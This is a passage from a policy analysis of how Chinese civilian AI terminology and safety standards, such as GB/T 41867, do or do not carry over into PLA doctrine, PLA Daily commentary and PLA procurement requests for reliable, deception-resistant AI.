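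The strongest evidence of copied wording is the command-and-control society's reliability standard, which adopts the definitions in the national standard GB/T 41867 and changes some of them. Its definition of reliability cites clause 3.4.4 of GB/T 41867 as the source, "with modifications" (有修改). The modified definition covers 对抗干扰, "adversarial interference". This phrase combines the machine-learning word for inputs designed to fool a model with the ordinary military word for jamming, so it could cover both a doctored picture and a noisy radio channel.

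Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, led the drafters, who included institutes from the shipbuilding, ordnance, aviation and military-electronics industries. This shows that a civilian definition reached defence-industry engineers, who adapted it. In a second kind of citation, the functional-safety standard relies on four civilian national standards, including TC260-style security rules for generative AI services and for the people who label training data.

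The drafting of these standards does not by itself show that the PLA has adopted them. China Agricultural University, an electric-power institute and the University of Warwick in Britain also helped to draft the reliability standard. It covers any complex intelligent system that works in an open, uncertain environment, which could be a missile, a power grid or a combine harvester. The functional-safety standard often seems to have been written with cars in mind, since the failures it lists include breaking traffic laws and planning an uncomfortable route. Companies that build both civilian and military systems will probably use such methods for both, because running two sets of tests costs more than running one. It has not been proven that any PLA office has required them to do so.

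A definition can also be borrowed for the wrong concept. The Tsinghua glossary's entry on swarms, in its section on intelligent and autonomous platforms, opens with a definition from GB/T 41867, which describes an "AI cluster" as a set of AI computing units under unified control. According to the notes that follow, these units include servers and accelerators. The definition describes data-centre hardware, and it got into an entry about swarms because Chinese uses the same word, 集群 (*jiqun*), for "cluster" and "swarm".

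The glossary then gives a second definition, from a textbook, in which a swarm can solve problems *without* central control. If a PLA buyer copied only the first definition into a drone contract, a supplier could meet it with a swarm that takes every order from one ground station and would stop working when the enemy jammed that station. The glossary clearly shows that military specialists took wording from the national standard, but they took the wrong definition.

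For controllability, some of the influence ran the other way, and Chinese ideas about stopping a machine draw partly on weapons diplomacy as well as on civilian engineering. The glossary's sources for that entry include the Foreign Ministry's 2021 position paper on military AI, its 2022 paper on AI ethics, and a 2023 guide to ethics standards from the civilian AI subcommittee. For traceability, the working group used the same guide and a 2019 report by United Nations experts on autonomous weapons.

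The working group also discussed "meaningful human control", which it calls an academic idea and not an official military term. It understands the phrase to mean that a person gives final confirmation at key points in a strike, such as target checking, lock-on and the moment before the attack. When the drone lost its radio link, an officer had already approved the target, but nobody could confirm the attack just before it happened. On the most natural reading of the group's description, the drone should not have fired.

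### The July column in *PLA Daily*

If civilian definitions had become part of military thinking, they would probably appear in *PLA Daily*. The column about the fast horse of AI, published there on 29 July 2026, comes close to using them. Wen and Yang use the vocabulary of civilian governance, warning of algorithmic discrimination, poisoned data and deepfakes. They want clear boundaries between the responsibilities of developers, users and regulators. They argue that AI safety is ultimately a technical problem that only better technology can solve.

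They also ask for technical standards on safety and ethics to be built into AI research and development at an early stage (前置嵌入). The standards committees would say something similar. For a drone, this would mean deciding, before training the model, what the drone should do if it loses its radio link and how often it may mistake a truck for a tank. A developer who first meets such a limit in final testing may have to throw away the training data and start again.

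Wen and Yang's column never mentions weapons, and its examples of risk concern national security, social stability and citizens' rights in general. Seven weeks earlier, the same newspaper had printed Zeng and Zheng's requirements for military algorithms, which leave out most of the column's civilian concerns, including discrimination.

The column shows that civilian governance terms reach military readers with the newspaper's approval, but not that anyone expects weapons designers to follow them. Its general tone is unsurprising because it is a commentary on a speech Xi gave at a civilian AI conference. Wen and Yang may think the principle obviously covers weapons, but a designer would need that in writing.

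The column contains one idea with a clear military use. Wen and Yang want China to build an "independent and complete" supply of AI safety technology, along with monitoring platforms that automatically detect dangers from the laboratory to the finished product. An army that uses foreign software to look for flaws in its weapons would reveal those flaws to the supplier. The proposal extends the industrial sense of control to the tools for testing AI.

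### What the PLA asked its suppliers for

Purchases are better evidence of demand for explainable AI than newspapers and glossaries, whose writers lose nothing if nobody acts on them. A buyer who wants an explainable program has to ask for one and probably pay extra. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They concentrated on command, communications, surveillance and targeting, and read a large share of the relevant documents themselves.

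They report no request for explainability and mention no buyer who cited GB/T 41867, which was in force for most of the period. The one demand for "high reliability" they quote comes from a request for a "collaborative tactical cloud", a shared battlefield network. The buyer wanted the network's communications to be reliable and fast, a requirement that has no bearing on whether an algorithm can recognise a tank.

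The PLA did ask for several of Zeng and Zheng's other requirements, usually in more practical language:

- **Resistance to deception:** face recognition with "anti-spoofing features", software to see through the camouflage of hidden soldiers, and a set of four models for detecting deepfakes, with three collections of test data.
- **Resistance to interference:** algorithms to counter an enemy's jamming, and tools to help missiles tell targets from background clutter.
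- **Low error rates:** cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and others able to identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 per cent accuracy.

Actual purchases therefore address deception and interference, the two dangers that Zeng and Zheng single out. The figures for the cameras are far more useful than "zero tolerance", because a tester can check them. But "up to 97 per cent" is a ceiling, so a supplier could claim to meet it with 80 per cent, unless the original Chinese was stricter than the English summary.

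The other figure depends on what the buyer was counting. Suppose that an "erroneous capture" means matching a stranger to somebody else's stored face. One mistake in 10 million comparisons sounds almost perfect. But a different request asked for enough storage to hold at least five million faces. If a camera compared each passing stranger with five million faces, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be:

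1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent

Guards would have to stop about two strangers in every five. If the buyer meant one mistake in 10 million *people*, the same camera would be excellent. These requests may have nothing to do with each other, but they show why a precise number needs a precise definition, which a national terminology standard could provide for the PLA.

Little can be concluded from the lack of references to explainability. Probasco and colleagues studied what the PLA hoped to do with AI. They did not set out to count its quality requirements, and they avoided counting requests by type. They left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers, found no requests for major weapons systems and had no classified documents. Any requirement for explainable missile software would most likely be in material they did not have.

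Many of the purchases were also small experiments, often with a deadline of three to six months. A buyer who is only testing whether an idea works may sensibly leave explanations until later. The danger is that a successful prototype then goes into service without them. The shorter approval procedures that Zeng and Zheng recommend would make this easier.

Explanations are most useful to an officer who might overrule the software. If the PLA wants such software partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement, as Probasco and colleagues also suggest, it may have less reason to spend money on explanations.

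The PLA's requests are no longer online, but CSET has kept its collection and invites questions about its sources. A search of the original Chinese for 可解释 (explainable), 可靠 (reliable) and 41867, the number of the national standard, would be fairly quick. It would show how often buyers asked for these qualities and whether any of them used the standard to define them.
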